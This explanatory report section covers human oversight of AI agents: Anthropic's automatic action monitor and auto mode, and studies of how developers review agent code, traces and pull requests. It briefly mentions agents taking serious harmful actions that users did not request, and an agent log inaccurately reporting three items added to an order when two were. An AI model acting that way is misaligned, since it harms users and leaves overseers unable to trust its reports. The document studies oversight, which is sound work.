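Automatic review can also cover far more actions than people can. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026, a monitor inside Anthropic checked more than a billion decisions by the company's own agents before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. If people had answered a billion prompts at 5 seconds each, they would have needed about 1.4 million hours. The low block rate doesn't prove that the monitor works well, because it doesn't measure how many harmful decisions got through.

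Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. A language model graded the harm in each session. By its grading, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions included a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The safety systems may also have flagged the two kinds of session for different reasons, which would make the percentages hard to compare.

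The case for automatic review therefore depends on what it replaces. A classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions is a large improvement for someone who approves everything or has switched prompts off, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads and understands every request. In its August post, the company still recommends that people review important changes to production systems themselves.

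Anthropic says auto mode has since become the usual starting mode for Claude Code sessions in the terminal, though users can change it. A few actions, such as certain deletions of critical folders, still normally require a person's approval. A user who sees one prompt a week may take it more seriously than one who sees a hundred a day. But because she has not had to follow the agent's work, she may know less about it and need longer to judge the request.

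## Checking an AI agent's work during and after the run

A user who sees few approval prompts can still check the work after the agent finishes. She can do this at a convenient time without holding up the agent, but she has to judge work she hasn't followed.

Some mistakes also take longer to fix if the user waits until the end to check. Suppose an agent does a job in ten six-minute steps and misreads its instructions in the second step. If the user notices at once, the agent redoes six minutes of work. If she notices at the end, and every later step depended on the second, it redoes 54 minutes. If this happens in one job in ten, waiting adds an average of about five minutes of the agent's time per job, while watching every job would take an hour of the user's time. Checking later is better here, provided that she finds the mistake and can still undo it.

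### What developers do

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found four kinds of oversight work:

- **Control in advance:** setting limits before giving the agent a task, such as a list of things it may never delete.
- **Planning together:** agreeing on an approach with the agent, and often splitting a large job into pieces that the developer can test separately.
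- **Real-time monitoring:** watching the agent's logs or stated reasoning as it works, and stopping it if necessary.
- **Later review:** checking and correcting the finished work.

The developers talked most about reviewing the agents' work afterward and rarely monitored it in real time. Those who did mostly skimmed, or relied on indirect signs of trouble such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that small tasks didn't need watching because the agents finished them quickly. Stepping in partway could also be inefficient. One developer found that new instructions didn't get the agent back on track, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

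Reviewing the work later was also hard. One developer spent quite a bit of time working out how to change a font size because the agent had written the code. When an agent fixed one problem, developers felt they had to reread everything in case it had changed something else.

Developers therefore took shortcuts. Some treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although a test covers only the cases somebody thought to include. Others skimmed the results for anything odd. Some trusted the agent and checked its work least on subjects they didn't know, where they were also least able to notice a mistake.

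Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. The developers checked work more carefully when the stakes were higher. One let agents run freely on prototypes, while another read every line of serious work because colleagues would need to know how it behaved. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so the interviews are better evidence that these habits exist than of how common they are.

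The finding that developers rarely monitor agents may be consistent with the survey by Wu and colleagues a year later, in which 57% said they watched an agent's output and intervened when needed. Someone who glances at the screen now and then could truthfully say this, and so could someone who reads every step. The interviewees who "rarely monitored" may therefore have behaved much like many of the 57%.

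The tasks and people may also have differed. Developers in 2026 may have been giving agents longer jobs, which leave more time to watch and put more work at risk if no one does. About a third of the survey's respondents were freelance or independent developers, whereas most of the interviewees worked for one large company. To find out, researchers would have to record what both kinds of developer look at during short and long tasks.

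The survey supports the interview finding that reviewing is difficult. Among respondents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

### Code that looks right

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find such problems. Thirty-six participants, most with intermediate programming skills, completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct piece of code, one with a visible failure and one with a *silent defect*. The visible failure made the automatic checks fail, with a comment that pointed to the problem. The code with the silent defect passed the checks. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their instructions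 included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

In one task, the code had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the silent defect was that it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal the problem. But a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see the full charge as the total instead of zero.

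Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39%. The table shows how far they got.

| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Tested something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

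(Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages.) Most of those who failed had therefore done some checking, and a manager who counted test runs would have thought nearly everyone diligent. In 23 tasks they did only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five, they had the revealing evidence but didn't realise what it meant.

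The participants' confidence was no better a guide. They rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a silent defect and gave a valid rating. In the first round, average confidence was 4.3 when they had fixed the defect and 4.1 when they had not. An employer therefore couldn't find the work that needs a second look by asking reviewers how sure they are. The participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.1 for defects they caught and 3.5 for those they missed.

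Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the extra time went to correcting the defect and testing the correction after they found it, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the rest.

Participants with more programming skill also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit Mitchell and colleagues' argument, taken from Bainbridge, that a supervisor needs the skills to do the work she has handed over.

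Dissanayake and colleagues also asked whether a visible failure made people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came in the task right after the failure, but in 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The pattern resembles complacency, as if one success were enough to restore trust, but the 11 cases came from only six people, and two more fixes would have tripled the rate.

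Another reason for doubt is that participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If a failure made people alert for a while and the effect then faded, their performance should have returned to about 39%, not dropped to 9%. The researchers still found a difference after allowing for task difficulty, but they call the result suggestive, and chance probably widened the gap.

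Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed. They didn't check more often, but they recognised more of the defects. Practice may explain some of this improvement, and one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. Even so, telling reviewers which of their approved changes later failed seems worth trying.

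The overall rate of 39% doesn't apply to other work. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another, so different tasks would have produced a different average. Professional reviewers usually know their own code better than these participants knew theirs, but they review much larger changes.

### Reading an agent's trace

Many tasks have no automatic tests. If an agent researches a question on the web, the user may have to check the work by reading its *trace*, the record of its steps and stated reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, an experimental system that operates a web browser.

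In the first study, participants used the ordinary trace, a long list of actions with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common fault was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, and participants noticed it three times. They complained that the traces were long and repetitive.

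The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. However, they took almost nine minutes per answer with the checklist, compared with six and a half with the others. Each kind of summary came with different questions, which could account for some of the difference.

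The participants' reasons for accepting wrong answers may be more useful than the percentages. Participants often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. But an agent can take a reasonable step, such as looking up a price on the aquarium's website, and still read the wrong price. A summary that lists the steps without the details can reassure people while leaving out the error.

The third study compared an improved checklist, linked to the full trace, with the ordinary trace. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

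| Measure | Ordinary trace | Trace with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer, out of seven | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the checklist helped them work faster but didn't help them find more errors. It also seems to have made them more confident when they were wrong, though all these estimates are uncertain because there were only 12 participants.

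The checklist's green ticks may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's account, so any requirement the agent wrongly reported as met also got a tick. In the first study, one participant believed a log entry saying that the agent had added three items to a food order, but the basket in the browser contained only two. Checking the basket would have been quicker and more reliable than reading the log.

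### More code than reviewers can read

Developers on a team usually submit code as a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that a colleague reviews before it is added to the shared program. AI agents have made pull requests much quicker to produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to double their output with AI.

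They reached the target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Total pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
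| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

There were about 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, so people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many, even though this was a smaller share of the total. The number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold, because the company had kept up by leaving more of the checking to software.

Studies of public code give mixed results on how much review AI-assisted changes receive. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers software from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with it. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the others, so AI use can't fully explain the decline. *How Do AI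 Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined drew more comments on average than those from people.

Reviewers may also grow more lenient toward agents' code with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their detailed comments fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient overall. As with ignored alarms, the cause could be fatigue, or reviewers could have correctly learned from experience that the agents' code needs less scrutiny. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many approved changes were defective.

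### What flat revert rates show

A *revert* is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused trouble. If thinner review had let through many more serious defects, developers might have had to revert a larger share of changes. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and the share accepted into the shared program stayed roughly flat.

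The flat acceptance rate is weak evidence of quality, because a lenient reviewer accepts bad code as well as good. The revert rate is good evidence against a sudden surge of obvious failures, since customers and monitoring software would have noticed those even if no reviewer had.

But a revert requires somebody to notice a defect, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of repairing it. Roughly,

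$$R = d \times q \times v$$

where $R$ is the share of changes that developers revert, $d$ is the share with a serious defect, $q$ is the probability that someone notices the defect and finds its source, and $v$ is the probability that they then revert the change. Suppose that 2% of changes are defective, people trace half of the defects, and they revert every change they trace. The revert rate is 1%. If defects double to 4% and people trace only a quarter of them, it is still 1%, but three times as many defects remain in the program for each change made. People who no longer read the code may well be slower to trace its faults.

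A flat failure rate can also hide a growing number of failures when output rises. He and colleagues estimate that with heavy AI use, developers made 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts. Reverts fell relative to pull requests, but developers still had more of them to handle.

A flat rate also doesn't show whether the lost human reviews had been useful. They may have rarely caught anything, or the automated reviewers may have caught the same defects. Or the damage may take years to appear, as with code that nobody understands well enough to change. The measures used by He and colleagues miss defects, service failures and maintenance problems, as they acknowledge. The company could learn more by having skilled reviewers re-examine a random sample of the changes that people approved without comment.

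### When later review is enough

Later review can replace live supervision if the user can still undo the work when she reviews it and can check it without relying on the agent's own account. If the agent works on a separate copy of a program, the user can discard its changes. Tests that the team wrote from the requirements before the agent started help her check the code independently. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, it can misunderstand a requirement, such as how refunds should work, in the same way in both, and the tests will pass even though the code is wrong.

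If an agent merges customer records on a copy of the database, a separate program can check the copy before it goes live to confirm that no invoices have disappeared and that the balances still add up. These checks would still pass if the agent had merged two different people named J. Silva, so a person also needs to look at the original records for a sample of merges, including the doubtful ones.

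The user also has to review the work before its mistakes become hard or impossible to undo. A reviewer who reaches the job on the tenth day can't use a backup that the company keeps for only seven. Once staff have added new invoices to a merged record, someone has to decide which Silva each invoice belongs to before restoring the original records.

A payment or an e-mail takes effect outside the system before anyone reviews the run, so it needs a limit or an approval beforehand. Reviewing the finished product may also fail to reveal an incident. Wu and colleagues point out that an agent can expose a password by reading a file and leave no trace of this in the code. Only 20% of their respondents said they logged or audited agents' actions, so many of the others might have had little to examine after such an incident.

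Some errors are visible only to someone who knows what the agent did. A merged record for J. Silva with one name and one address looks normal unless the reviewer knows that there used to be two addresses and the agent discarded one. An estimated saving on aquarium passes looks the same as one based on a real price. For work like this, the system that carries out the agent's actions should record each one and the information it replaced, so that the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary.

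A complete log still takes time to read. If judging the fortieth step requires understanding a choice the agent made at the third, the user may do better to check that choice when the agent makes it. This interrupts her once, at a point she picked in advance, and she doesn't have to reconstruct the later steps to find out where the work went wrong.
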